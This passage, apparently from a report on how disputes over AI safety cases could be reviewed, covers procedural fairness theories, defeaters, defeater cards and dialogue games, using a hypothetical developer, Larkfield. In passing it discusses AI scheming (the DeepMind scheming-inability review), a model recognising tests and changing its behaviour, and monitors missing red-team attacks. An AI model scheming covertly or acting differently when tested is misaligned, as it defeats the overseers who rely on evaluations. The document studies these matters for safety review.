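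Reviews of AI safety cases often resemble the pairs with one partisan, because the developer argues for release, the evaluator tries to be neutral, and nobody is assigned to argue against release. If the result applies to these reviews, even an honest evaluator will not fully correct the developer's slant. The problem is probably worse in practice, because the students drew on the same pool of facts, while a developer controls what its evaluator can see. Adding an opponent also has a drawback. When the original evidence is representative, two partisans make a lopsided dispute look closer than it is.

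Another experiment, described in Diamond and Zeisel's review of Thibaut and Walker's 1975 book, tested the decider's own bias. Half of the subjects first read a series of cases in which the conduct at issue was mostly unlawful. All the subjects then heard 50 statements about a new case, 25 on each side. The earlier cases influenced verdicts more when one person presented all the evidence than when opposing presenters did. Similarly, a reviewer who has just read ten weak safety cases might judge an eleventh too harshly.

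Participants also tended to prefer the adversarial procedure. In *Procedure and Outcome Effects on Reactions to Adjudicated Resolution of Conflicts*, 111 male undergraduates faced a charge they knew they were innocent of, and those who took part saw the adversarial trial as fairer than the alternative. *Reactions to Procedural Models for Adjudicative Conflict Resolution* found that 178 people in the United States, Britain, France and West Germany generally preferred adversarial models. But Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, cites a later study in which Dutch participants preferred the inquisitorial system and thought it fairer.

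Diamond and Zeisel admired the experiments but doubted that they showed which real system is better. The subjects were students, and the inquisitorial version was at times a parody, with a judge who learned things only by questioning the parties. In real European courts, opposing lawyers suggest most of the evidence and can question witnesses after the judge has finished. The reviewers also noted that a student had a single case to win. A busy lawyer may settle a weak case and work on something else, and a hospital with no budget for AI experts may do the same. These criticisms seriously weaken any claim that adversarial procedure is better overall. They do less to weaken the finding about a lone partisan, which depends on one side selecting its evidence while nobody selects evidence for the other side.

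In a 1978 theory, which Sevier sets out, Thibaut and Walker recommended inquisitorial procedure for disputes about truth, in which everyone gains from the right answer, and adversarial procedure for conflicts of interest, in which one party gains at the other's expense. For the few disputes that involve both, they proposed two stages, one for each kind of question.

The Larkfield dispute appears to involve both a question of truth, how often monitoring misses an attack, and what is largely a conflict of interest, how many assisted criminals society should tolerate. An investigator could establish the miss rate before a more representative body hears arguments about the risk. But Larkfield does not gain from an accurate miss rate if the rate is high, so it has a stake even in the factual stage. The inferences are also hard to assign to either stage, because choosing between 0.15 and 65 percent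 depends on assumptions about attackers that each side has an interest in shaping.

Sevier tested parts of the theory on members of the public, who saw guilt in a trial as mainly a question of truth and punishment as mainly a question of justice. They were more willing to accept a tribunal and its decision when the procedure suited the kind of dispute, such as an inquisitorial procedure for a factual dispute. So a format that suits a dispute about test results may lose public acceptance when it is used to decide what risk is acceptable.

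### Leventhal's six criteria

In *What Should Be Done with Equity Theory?* (1980), the psychologist Gerald Leventhal looked beyond trials to how people allocate money, jobs and other goods. *Organizational Justice* lists five of his criteria for a fair procedure: consistency, suppression of bias, accuracy, correctability and ethicality. The sixth is representativeness, meaning that the procedure reflects the concerns of the groups it affects.

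For Larkfield, consistency would mean that a regulator asks as much of a favoured national company as of a foreign one. A regulator can suppress bias by, for example, barring reviewers who own Larkfield shares. Accuracy requires good information, such as full logs instead of a summary. A decision is correctable if someone can reopen it when a new jailbreak appears. Ethicality rules out deceiving or threatening the people involved. Representativeness would include the hospital, which natural justice might leave out.

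It is less clear whether the criteria describe what is fair or what feels fair. People may feel well treated by a polite panel that ignores what they say. *How do we know when we are treated fairly?* distinguishes normative from descriptive approaches to such rules, and notes that scholars have seldom analysed the rules themselves. The criteria are also unranked, so they cannot settle a conflict between, say, accuracy and representativeness. They are more useful for spotting what a procedure lacks than for choosing between two imperfect procedures.

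### Accountability for reasonableness

Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed "accountability for reasonableness" for health services that must decide which treatments to fund. People disagree about what justice requires, so Daniels and Sabin looked for a process whose results fair-minded people could accept anyway. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* sets out four conditions. The decision must rest on reasons that fair-minded people would agree are relevant. The decision and its reasons must be public. People must be able to challenge the decision and get it revised. Voluntary or public regulation must ensure that the other three conditions are met.

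This fits disputes about acceptable risk better than the courtroom models, because no test could show that the hospital or Larkfield is right. Publicity would require Larkfield to say how many assisted criminals it considers tolerable, and why. Relevance would exclude reasons such as the chief executive's bonus.

Other reasons are harder to classify. Larkfield might argue that a rival will release a similar model next month anyway. The hospital could answer that a rival's recklessness is no excuse, and both could be fair-minded. *The ethical canary* reports that critics have found the relevance condition indeterminate, and adds that people can reasonably disagree about what makes a procedure fair, as well as about outcomes. This is a serious problem because the framework is meant to help where people disagree about values, and their disagreement extends to which reasons count.

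*An ethical analysis of policy dialogues* argues that meetings held to inform health policy should be judged by the substance of the discussion and by what they achieve, as well as by whether the process is legitimate. Similarly, a regulator could follow the procedure for a dispute, publishing its reasons and hearing an appeal, and still make a bad decision to approve a model because it misread the logs.

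### Input, throughput and output

In political science, legitimacy concerns why people should accept an authority. Fritz Scharpf divided the European Union's legitimacy into input, meaning participation by the people, and output, meaning effective results for the people. Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* added throughput, the quality of the governing process between the two, including its efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to consultation.

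A developer that decides alone relies almost entirely on output legitimacy, asking the public to trust it because its models have not caused a disaster. An elected legislature provides input legitimacy when it sets the acceptable level of risk, and a regulator provides throughput legitimacy when it publishes its reasoning and consults hospitals.

Output, meaning the results a procedure produces, is a poor basis for legitimacy when the worst harms are rare. A developer could make twenty reckless releases, each with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and still have about an 82 percent chance of causing none. Relying on input, meaning participation by the people affected, is a problem because those at risk from a model may live in countries that have no vote over the developer or its regulator.

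Throughput legitimacy is attractive because outsiders can observe it while a dispute is going on. But it can also hide a body's lack of a mandate and its poor results. Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, considers it indispensable but accepts that it cannot substitute for input or output legitimacy. An evaluator with excellent methods therefore has a good claim to be believed about test results, but a much weaker claim to decide which risks the public should bear.

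### A checklist for dispute procedures

No single theory covers everything that matters in a dispute over a safety case. Together they suggest ten questions to ask of any format.

| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| Notice and reasons | Do the parties learn the case against them, and does the decider explain the decision? |
| Right to be heard | Can each party answer before the decision, or promptly afterwards if the decision cannot wait? |
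| Access to evidence | Can critics read the logs, question the testers and rerun important tests? |
| Impartial decider | Is the decider free of financial, career and political ties to either side? |
| Equal resources | Can the weaker side afford the experts and time it needs? |
| Standing for outsiders | Can people who bear the risk take part, or does somebody represent them? |
| Protection of secrets | Can the parties use sensitive evidence without leaking it? |
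| Speed | Does the decision come while it can still make a difference? |
| Appeal | Can a different person or body correct a mistake? |
| Accuracy | Does the procedure tend to accept adequate cases and reject inadequate ones? |

The criteria include speed and the protection of secrets because a procedure without them would be useless or dangerous. But in AI disputes, these two conflict with most of the other criteria.

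If Larkfield publishes the transcripts of the three attacks that got past both of its defences, it gives criminals three working methods. If it withholds them, the hospital's expert cannot tell whether all three used one trick, which Larkfield could fix, or three unrelated ones, which would suggest that many more exist. Larkfield also has commercial secrets, such as its training methods, and a government may have intelligence that it won't show to either party. Evaluators need some secrecy too, because a developer that knows the test questions can train its model to pass.

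A regulator could let a security-cleared advocate read the transcripts on the hospital's behalf. This would be much better than a summary written by Larkfield, but the advocate could not ask the hospital's engineers about the details, and the hospital might lose without learning why. The public would have to trust people it cannot check. There would also be fewer possible deciders, since many people with both the clearance and the expertise have worked for the government or a developer.

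Speed matters because a year-long appeal could end with a ruling on a model that is already obsolete. But a short deadline is hardest on the side with fewer staff. Larkfield wrote the safety case and knows where everything is, whereas the hospital may need a month to find an expert who can read it. Delay also favors one side. Larkfield gains from every postponement if the model stays on sale during the dispute, and its opponents gain if the release has to wait. Secrecy adds to the delay because redacting documents and clearing advocates to see confidential material take time.

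A regulator can reduce this pressure by limiting the release while the dispute continues. If only a few hundred vetted firms can use Larkfield's model, each day of the dispute exposes fewer people to harm than a full release would and costs Larkfield less than a complete ban would. The hospital's expert then has time to read the logs, and the firms' use of the model provides new evidence, though not about how criminals would behave.

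## What counts as an objection to a safety case

Once the hospital's expert has Larkfield's logs, they have to turn any problem they find into an objection that Larkfield can answer. "I don't trust this safety case" is too vague. Safety engineers call a usable objection a defeater, which is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or the reasoning that connects the two.

### Rebutting and undercutting

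A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false. For example, Larkfield claims that attackers cannot get serious help with cyberattacks from its model. If police find ransomware on a criminal's laptop, and records show that Larkfield's model wrote it through the company's API, the claim as stated is false, however good the testing was.

An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence does not support the claim, even though the claim may still be true. Suppose the logs show that the testers wrote all 2,000 attempts in English. The safeguards may work just as well in Russian or Portuguese, but the test provides very little evidence either way.

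Some authors divide objections more finely. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) reserves "undercutting" for flaws in an inference and uses "undermining" for doubts about the evidence itself. If a faulty script had counted every apology from the model as a block, that would undermine the figure of 1,970 blocked attempts. The English-only problem would not, because the figure would still be correct. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), which sets out a method for building and challenging safety cases, uses "undercutting" more broadly, for whenever the evidence is too weak to justify the claim.

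They suggest comparing how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. With *e* for the evidence, *c* for the claim and ¬*c* for its negation, one popular measure is

(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | ¬*c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | ¬*c*)).

The measure is near zero for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose a high block rate in English has a probability of 0.9 if the safeguards work in every language, and 0.8 if they fail in some. The measure is then (0.9 − 0.8)/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 0.06. If the testers had used twenty languages, the two probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.1, and the measure would be 0.8. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers on these judgements, and think that "low", "medium" and "high" are enough. The comparison is still a good way to explain an undercutting objection to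 a developer, because it shows that the test would probably have given the same result even if the claim were false.

Critics who cannot use the model can often raise only undercutting objections. These are enough if the developer has the burden of proof, because an unsupported claim then fails. If critics have to prove danger, they need a rebuttal, and the most convincing rebuttals tend to become possible after somebody has been hurt.

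*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) contains both kinds of objection. Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. It claimed that a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause such harm, because people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause it. The six reviewers offered two accidents as counterexamples, neither of which required stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

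The CrowdStrike outage seems a strong rebuttal. Google DeepMind could reply that it was an accident, but a saboteur could presumably do on purpose what an employee did by mistake. Knight Capital's loss is a weaker example because it falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm.

The reviewers also undercut the same step. Google DeepMind had labelled the support for it "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short analogy with human employees, with no formal threat model or worked example.

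Some of their other objections were about unclear terms, and so were neither rebutting nor undercutting. The safety case did not define "severe harm", and it was unclear whether "internal deployment" extended to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Until a developer settles what a claim means, nobody can tell whether it is true or whether the evidence supports it.

### Recording an objection

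Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it and evidence at the bottom. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a widely used notation for these trees, uses rectangles for claims and circles for evidence. Version 3, published in May 2021, added "dialectic" symbols for objections. *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021), a set of slides from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) working group that maintains the standard, connects the change with Haddon-Cave's criticisms of bias in safety cases.

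To raise an objection in GSN, a critic draws a dashed arrow from the objection to the box or line it challenges. If the objection succeeds, a cross goes over its target. The English-only objection would point at the line between the test results and the claim that safeguards block harmful requests. A cross there would mean that the results don't support the claim, not that either is false. The ransomware objection would point at the main claim. Larkfield could challenge an objection in the same way, by drawing an arrow to it. Against the English-only objection, for example, it might have evidence that the safeguards translate every request into English before checking it.

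*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes software in which a critic can attach an objection, shown as a red oval, to any part of a safety case. The software then automatically treats that part as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim. The developer cannot close the case until someone has dealt with the objection.

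The software does not check whether an objection has merit, so a silly one blocks the case as effectively as a serious one until a person investigates it. Critics therefore have a lot of power if they can add objections themselves, but almost none if they have to ask the developer to add them.

### From doubt to decision

An objection can start out vague. Bloomfield and colleagues accept "I think there's something missing here" as a first entry, provided that someone later dismisses it or sharpens it into a specific claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends that the team writing the case search for defeaters first, followed by colleagues who did not work on it, and then outsiders. It mentions an external review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of inadvertent launch. A reviewer who wants a more systematic search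 can try to build a countercase, a full argument that the main claim is false.

The critic then has to identify which part of the safety case the objection affects, because its importance depends on that. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an invented company, RobotCorp, that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. It lists 18 defeaters, with a target, status and severity for each. One is that the model might recognise a test and change its behaviour. The paper grades this as high severity for the argument that the model is unable to scheme, but as irrelevant to the argument that RobotCorp's controls would catch harmful code. In Larkfield's case, the figures for safeguards and for monitoring come from the same 2,000 attempts, so the English-only objection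 damages both claims.

Once the objection has been graded, Larkfield answers it. Larkfield could refute the objection by repeating the exercise in twenty languages and getting the same results. If the new tests show that the safeguards fail in some languages, the objection is sustained, and Larkfield has to change the model, its safeguards or the claim. For example, it might make the model refuse requests in those languages. It can then mark the objection as addressed and keep it on file, so that a later reviewer with the same worry can see what happened.

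The remaining option is to accept the objection as a residual doubt. Bloomfield and colleagues allow this only if the flaw is insignificant enough, and someone must explicitly judge that it is.

In the RobotCorp example, a redesign had made one of the 18 defeaters obsolete and the other 17 were unresolved. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues treat an open defeater as showing where the case needs more evidence or argument, not as a sign that the case will fail. They also changed the decision the case was meant to support, from deploying the agent to continuing to invest in controls and evidence. This is sensible, because an objection that should stop a release may not justify stopping work on the safeguards.

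### Which objection to tackle first

Barrett, Fox and colleagues propose a way to rank defeaters, which they apply to part of a published template for a safety case about cyberattacks. Defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument come first. Next are those that would force the widest changes if they succeeded. The developer ranks the rest by a score:

(probability that the defeater is sustained + impact on confidence in the main claim) / effort to resolve it.

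Probability, impact and effort each run from 0 to 1, and a team can give them different weights. The example has two defeaters. The first is that new kinds of cyberattack can go undetected for weeks, which casts doubt on a claim that monitoring will detect them within a day. It has a probability of 0.75, an impact of 0.08 and an effort of 0.6, and it scores 1.38. The second is that managers under commercial pressure may not follow the shutdown protocol. It has a probability of 0.65, an impact of 0.03 and an effort of 0.8, and it scores 0.85. The team should therefore investigate the monitoring problem first.

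These inputs are hypothetical. Because the formula adds probability to impact, an objection with no impact would score 4 if it were probably right (0.8) and easy to check (0.2), which would rank it above both objections in the example. The ranking makes some sense for a developer that intends to resolve every objection and wants quick progress, but it would be a poor way for a regulator to choose which three objections to hear in an afternoon, because severity should then count for much more.

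The probabilities are also hard to obtain. Barrett, Fox and colleagues asked 50 simulated experts, all copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, to estimate how likely eight defeaters from the template were to be sustained. The estimates were between 62 and 73 percent for seven of them and 19 percent for the eighth, that models might scheme to get around fine-tuning. Repeated runs gave similar answers, and on 100 forecasting questions the method was better calibrated than the human forecasts on the website Metaculus. But those questions were about public events whose outcomes eventually become known, so good calibration on them may not carry over to judging whether a safety argument is flawed. Fifty copies of one model are also likely to overlook the same flaws.

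### What a reviewer should write down

An objection that made sense in a meeting may be useless a year later if nobody recorded the reasons for it. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers, draws 16 documentation criteria from them, and presents a standard card for recording objections. Each card has an identifier, a tag, a type, a version, a date and a status. The remaining fields cover six questions, shown here with possible entries for the English-only objection.

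| Question | What the reviewer records | Possible entry for Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| What? | The part of the case in doubt, the objection and its source | The claim that safeguards block harmful requests; all tests were in English; found in the logs |
| Why? | The reasons, assumptions, severity and likely impact | Criminals write in many languages; high severity |
| Who? | The reviewers' expertise and any automated tools | A hospital security engineer; no tools |
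| When? | The trigger, frequency and stage of the system's life | Any request in another language, from release onwards |
| Where? | The component and the conditions of use | The safeguards, on the website and programming interface |
| How? | The response, how reliable it is, its limits and the remaining risk | Retest in twenty languages; rarer languages remain untested |

One of the two worked examples in *Defeater Cards* is a drone that must detect and avoid other aircraft. Its safety case assumed that combining several sensors makes detection more reliable. The card records that badly calibrated sensors can instead amplify each other's errors, that this happened in 15 of 100 test missions, and that the proposed fix is unavailable on some airframes. This is much more useful than an objection like "unless it doesn't work", which is roughly how Gohar and colleagues characterise several defeaters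 in the literature.

The cards have had little testing beyond these examples, and Gohar and colleagues leave user studies for future work. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a developer tries to make the case look robust by recording many minor objections and omitting or misclassifying the serious ones.

The form could also disadvantage outsiders. A critic who has seen only a public summary may be unable to name the faulty component or judge a proposed fix. If a regulator rejected incomplete forms, it would exclude many of the people the developer had told least. A fairer rule would require the critic to fill in the "what" and "why", and the developer to supply most of the rest.

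### How well reviewers find objections

There is more evidence about how people look for defeaters than about how many they miss. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. The most common methods were peer review, defeaters and checklists. The interviewees preferred qualitative methods and had concerns about numerical ones. They also complained of extra work, poor guidance and subjective results. The researchers recruited the interviewees from their own professional networks, so the sample may not be typical. Popular methods also don't necessarily find the worst flaws.

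Diemert and colleagues also describe a disagreement about whether resolving a defeater makes a safety case stronger than it was before the defeater was raised. One view is that it only restores the case to its earlier strength. Another is that the case deserves extra credit for surviving a challenge. One measure based on the second view counts the share of identified defeaters that have been resolved, so 18 out of 20 is better than 10 out of 20. Larkfield could raise its score on this measure by inventing trivial objections and answering them. A case should get credit for surviving a challenge, but only if the challenge had a real chance of succeeding.

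*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) sorts defeaters, or objections to a safety case, into seven broad categories, including logical fallacies, problems with the operating context and problems with the evidence. One evidence problem was a wind model whose training data left out the effect of tall buildings. The researchers looked for examples published from 2004 to 2024, but many papers had partial safety cases and no defeaters. They ended up with six safety arguments from ten papers, including some of their own work on drones. A reviewer could use the categories as a checklist, but with a sample this small, the list is likely to miss some kinds of objection, especially to frontier AI.

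Researchers have also tried to automate the search for defeaters. *CoDefeater* (2024) explored in two case studies whether language models could help analysts find them, and the GPT-4 Turbo study tested one model on the same task. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because the models have improved so much.

*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four models could use formal review criteria to review safety and other assurance cases from healthcare, cars and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1, with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash behind them. The paper concluded that the models could assist human reviewers but not replace them, since they sometimes invented problems or made comments too generic to be useful. Yu and colleagues scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, and a review can do well on all three while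 missing the most dangerous flaw.

Current models are much stronger than these four and would probably produce better objections. They would certainly produce many of them with little effort. A developer could use the models to find flaws before release, but a critic could also submit 5,000 plausible objections overnight, and someone would have to sort through them.

### When to stop

Someone can always think of another doubt about a safety case, so requiring developers to resolve every conceivable one would prevent Larkfield and everyone else from ever releasing anything. But if Larkfield decides which doubts count, it can dismiss the ones it cannot answer, and every safety case will pass.

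Under Bloomfield and Rushby's criterion, the developer must have dealt with every identified doubt, and no credible doubt that would change the conclusion can remain. Residual doubts are allowed if someone has examined them and made a conscious decision about them. The criterion rules out endless speculation, but somebody still has to decide which doubts are credible and which are small enough to accept.

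A reasonable minimum is that an objection should identify the part of the case it challenges, give a reason, and be able to change the decision if it is right. Larkfield should have to answer "the testers wrote only in English", but not "the testers might have missed something".

An objection can count even if no further evidence could settle it. For example, one of RobotCorp's high-severity defeaters is that using the agent may change how employees behave in ways that nobody can foresee. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues say that no further evidence or better argument can resolve it. The defeater targets the claim that RobotCorp has identified all the residual risks. No company could establish that claim, so the honest response is probably to withdraw it.

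Small doubts also add up. Barrett, Fox and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case with seven components, all of which had to hold. If the components are independent and equally reliable, 95 percent confidence in the whole requires

*p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* ≈ 0.993.

Each component therefore needs about 99.3 percent confidence, which they think would be extremely difficult to achieve. The same arithmetic applies to residual doubts. If Larkfield accepts 40 of them, each with a 0.05 percent chance of making the system unsafe, the total could be as high as 2 percent, twice the 1 percent threshold in the earlier calculation. So the decision-maker needs a limit on the combined risk from residual doubts as well as on each one.

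But a limit on the total gives developers an incentive to write down fewer doubts. One partial remedy is to estimate how many flaws nobody has found. Suppose two reviewers work separately, and one finds 12 flaws while the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The first reviewer found 6 of the second's 10, which suggests that the first finds about 60 percent of all flaws, so the total is about 12/0.6 = 20. The reviewers have found 16 between them, so about 4 are still missing. This assumes that the reviewers are independent and that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice, both reviewers will tend to notice the obvious flaws, which makes the estimate too low, so if it is already high, the search should continue.

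Some residual doubts are hard to quantify. Barrett, Fox and colleagues consider a developer that relies on monitoring to catch new kinds of cyberattack. If some doubt about the monitoring remains, the developer has to assess how likely and how harmful the missed attacks would be, even though by definition nobody has seen them. They suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, so that the system can withstand a surprise.

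These rules need an impartial decider, and outsiders need a way to record specific objections without the developer's permission. The decider can also accept a remaining doubt on certain conditions. For example, the English-only objection might be tolerable while a few hundred vetted firms use Larkfield's model in English, as long as the objection reopens automatically when Larkfield offers the model to anyone else.

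## Settling disputes by structured dialogue

The hospital could start by putting the English-only objection to Larkfield directly. Informal talks tend to go badly, because either side can change the subject, quietly drop a claim that is in trouble, or bring it back a month later. Philosophers and computer scientists have designed sets of rules, known as dialogue games, that make these tactics harder. (The EU's AI Act also uses the phrase "structured dialogue", but for talks between its AI Office and a developer, which need not follow rules like these.)

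### How a dialogue game works

The rules of a dialogue game determine which moves people can make, who can move next, which replies they can give, and when the dialogue ends. The players also keep a public record of each side's commitments, meaning the statements it has made or accepted and has not taken back. Prakken (2006), in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, lists the most common moves and their effects on this record. If *C* is the set of a speaker's commitments before a move, then:

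- claiming or conceding *p* changes it to *C* ∪ {*p*};
- retracting *p* changes it to *C* − {*p*};
- asking why *p* is true leaves it unchanged;
- arguing for *p* on the basis of some reasons adds at least those reasons to *C*.

In Prakken's example, Paul claims that his car is safe because it has an airbag. Olga concedes the airbag but cites newspaper reports of airbags expanding without cause. Paul concedes that the papers reported this but replies that newspapers are unreliable about technology. Olga then points out that the car has a very high top speed, and Paul retracts his claim. Olga wins even though she never answered his objection about the newspapers. A safety reviewer might want a stricter rule, since an unanswered objection may matter later.

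Commitments can differ from beliefs. Prakken mentions a defendant who publicly maintains his innocence while knowing that he is guilty. This difference makes the record more useful in a safety dispute, because the hospital only has to find out which statements Larkfield will stand by, without proving what its engineers privately think.

### Why a review mixes several kinds of dialogue

The right rules depend on what the dialogue is for. The argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe distinguished six types, four of which matter most here. In an information-seeking dialogue, one person asks a question that the other should be able to answer. In an inquiry, nobody knows the answer at first and everyone works together to find it. In persuasion, people disagree and each tries to win the other over. In negotiation, they divide something scarce and each wants the largest share. (The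 remaining two are deliberation about what to do, and quarrels.)

A regulator's review of Larkfield's safety case could easily contain all four types of dialogue. The regulator asks which languages the testers used, which Larkfield already knows. Neither knows whether the safeguards work in Portuguese, so they must find out. They disagree about whether 0.15 or 65 percent is the relevant failure rate, so each tries to persuade the other. The regulator may then offer to accept a release to 500 firms if Larkfield pays for better monitoring. One type can also turn into another. Prakken notes that a request for information can lead to persuasion if the parties disagree about whether a source is credible.

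Mixing types of dialogue causes trouble because good conduct in one can be bad conduct in another. A negotiator can reasonably keep quiet about the worst terms they would accept. But if Larkfield withholds requested logs until the regulator offers something in return, the regulator has to judge the safety case without them. Agreement reached through inquiry is some evidence that the answer is right, whereas agreement reached through negotiation shows only that both sides preferred the deal to no deal.

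### The safety argument review model

In *Computer-assisted safety argument review* (2014), Yuan, Kelly and colleagues introduced the safety argument review model (SARM), which they believed was the first dialogue game for reviewing safety cases. They wanted it to support persuasion and requests for information, give the developer and the reviewer different moves, leave enough room for opinions, help expose fallacies, and be easy to learn.

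SARM's designers examined five existing dialogue games and found that each had at least one of three drawbacks: it was poor at gathering information, it used specialised moves that untrained people would struggle with, or its rules were long or complicated. Most of SARM's moves come from two of these games, which allowed only yes-or-no questions. SARM adds open questions because, under those rules, a reviewer could ask whether Larkfield had tested in Russian but not which languages it had tested in.

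The developer first enters its case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. The reviewer attaches objections to particular parts of the diagram, and the developer answers them and revises the case. They repeat this until the reviewer accepts or rejects the case, the developer withdraws it, or they reach a maximum number of rounds, if they agreed on one. The reviewer can make six types of move.

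| Reviewer's move | Purpose | Developer's permitted replies |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-argument | Argue for the opposite of a claim | Withdraw the claim, or defend it with another claim or a justification |
| Resolution demand | Point out commitments that seem to conflict | Withdraw one of them, or make a claim that explains the conflict |
| Challenge | Ask why something is true | Give a claim or a justification, or withdraw |
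| Question | Ask a yes-or-no question | Claim that the answer is yes or no, or withdraw |
| Query | Ask an open question | Give a claim, context or an assumption |
| Comment | Make any other remark | Add to the case, or comment in return |

Before ending a turn, the developer has to respond to every objection, and every line of argument in the diagram has to end in evidence. Only the developer has a record of commitments, so if the hospital dismissed the red-team exercise as worthless in one round and relied on its miss rate in the next, Larkfield would have no move that forced the hospital to choose between the two positions.

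The reviewer can question, query or comment on an assumption or a justification, but cannot challenge it. Larkfield could label its weakest step an assumption to avoid a challenge, but the reviewer could still ask whether the assumption is true. If Larkfield answers yes, it has made a claim, which the reviewer can challenge in the next round.

Researchers and students at the University of York turned the game into a program called DiaSAR. It shows the case both as a diagram and as a written dialogue. The reviewer right-clicks on part of the case to object to it, and the developer picks from a menu of replies the rules allow. When one side finishes its turn, the program emails the other.

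Four safety engineers and two experts in human-computer interaction evaluated the first version. Two safety engineers tested the third version, each playing both roles for about an hour, and completed their tasks without difficulty. Two interaction experts scored the program between 4 and 5 out of 5 on every usability criterion, with an average of 4.3. The testers wanted support for several developers and reviewers, and a warning when withdrawing one claim affects others.

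A few people found the software easy to use, but nobody measured whether reviewers found more flaws, or more serious ones, with it than with ordinary written comments. *Computer-assisted safety argument review* acknowledges that the quality of a review still depends largely on the skill of the people involved.

*Argument Schemes in Computer System Safety Engineering* (Yuan and Kelly, 2011) describes ten common forms of safety argument, most with questions that can help a less experienced reviewer test them. One form infers future risk from past data, which is how the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft classified a fuel leak as improbable. A reviewer should ask whether other sources agree with the data and whether anything has changed since the data were collected. Maintenance staff thought that leaks from the Nimrod's fuel couplings were far more frequent than the safety case implied, and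 engineers had modified the aircraft for in-flight refuelling.

*Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, 2016) proposed software that would translate each claim into formal logic and flag some flaws, such as an argument that a system is safe because each of its parts is safe, with nothing about how the parts interact. Interest in the general approach has continued. *Six Honest Serving Men for Today* (Chinneck and Oakshott, 2021) described a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club devoted to this kind of argument.

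### Ten moves in the Larkfield dispute

Suppose the hospital's security engineer reviews Larkfield's safety case under SARM's rules. Larkfield starts with four commitments:

- A: attackers cannot get serious help with cyberattacks from the model;
- B: safeguards block harmful requests;
- C: monitoring catches the rest in time;
- D: in the red-team exercise, safeguards blocked 1,970 of 2,000 attempts and monitoring flagged 27 of the other 30.

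| Move | What happens | Larkfield's commitments afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Query | The engineer asks which languages the testers used in D | A, B, C, D |
| 2. Challenge | The engineer asks why C is true when monitoring missed 3 of 30 | A, B, C, D |
| 3. Context | Larkfield answers move 1 by adding E: all the attempts were in English | A, B, C, D, E |
| 4. Justification | Larkfield answers move 2 by adding F: each attacker will have only one account | A, B, C, D, E, F |
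| 5. Challenge | The engineer asks why D supports B when criminals write in many languages | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 6. Question | The engineer asks whether F is true | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 7. Withdrawal | Larkfield answers move 5 by withdrawing B | A, C, D, E, F |
| 8. Claim | Larkfield replaces B with G: safeguards block harmful requests in English | A, C, D, E, F, G |
| 9. Withdrawal | Larkfield answers move 6 by withdrawing F | A, C, D, E, G |
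| 10. Challenge | The engineer asks why A is true when G covers only English | A, C, D, E, G |

Larkfield gave up F because defending it would have been harder. Answering yes to the engineer's question would have made F a claim, and Larkfield would have needed evidence that criminals do not open second accounts.

The engineer has missed, though, that F was Larkfield's only answer to the challenge about monitoring. Larkfield has withdrawn F, but C is still on the record and no rule revives the challenge, so the engineer has to notice this and challenge C again. A warning of the kind the York testers asked for could help.

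The ten moves have still produced a written admission from Larkfield that its test covered only English, so Larkfield cannot quietly rely on B in a later document. Larkfield could answer the last challenge by running more tests or narrowing its main claim, but it could also offer a weak justification and refuse to change its position. The engineer could then reject the safety case, and Larkfield could release the model anyway.

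### Agreeing beforehand what would change your mind

A dialogue game makes people give reasons without making them specify what evidence would change their minds. In adversarial collaboration, opponents agree on that evidence in advance, after showing that they can describe each other's views fairly, often with a neutral umpire. Researchers mostly use the method for scientific disputes. American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals* (2025) recalls that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman complained in 2003 about the needless acrimony of scientific arguments that had no structure or standards.

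The opponents look for a crux, a question whose answer would change somebody's mind about the main dispute. Suppose an independent team is about to attack Larkfield's safeguards in twenty languages. Larkfield thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the team will break them, and the hospital thinks there is a 50 percent chance. If the team succeeds, Larkfield will put the probability that the model is unsafe at 50 percent and the hospital will put it at 60. If the team fails, they will put it at 1 and 4 percent. Their present views are therefore

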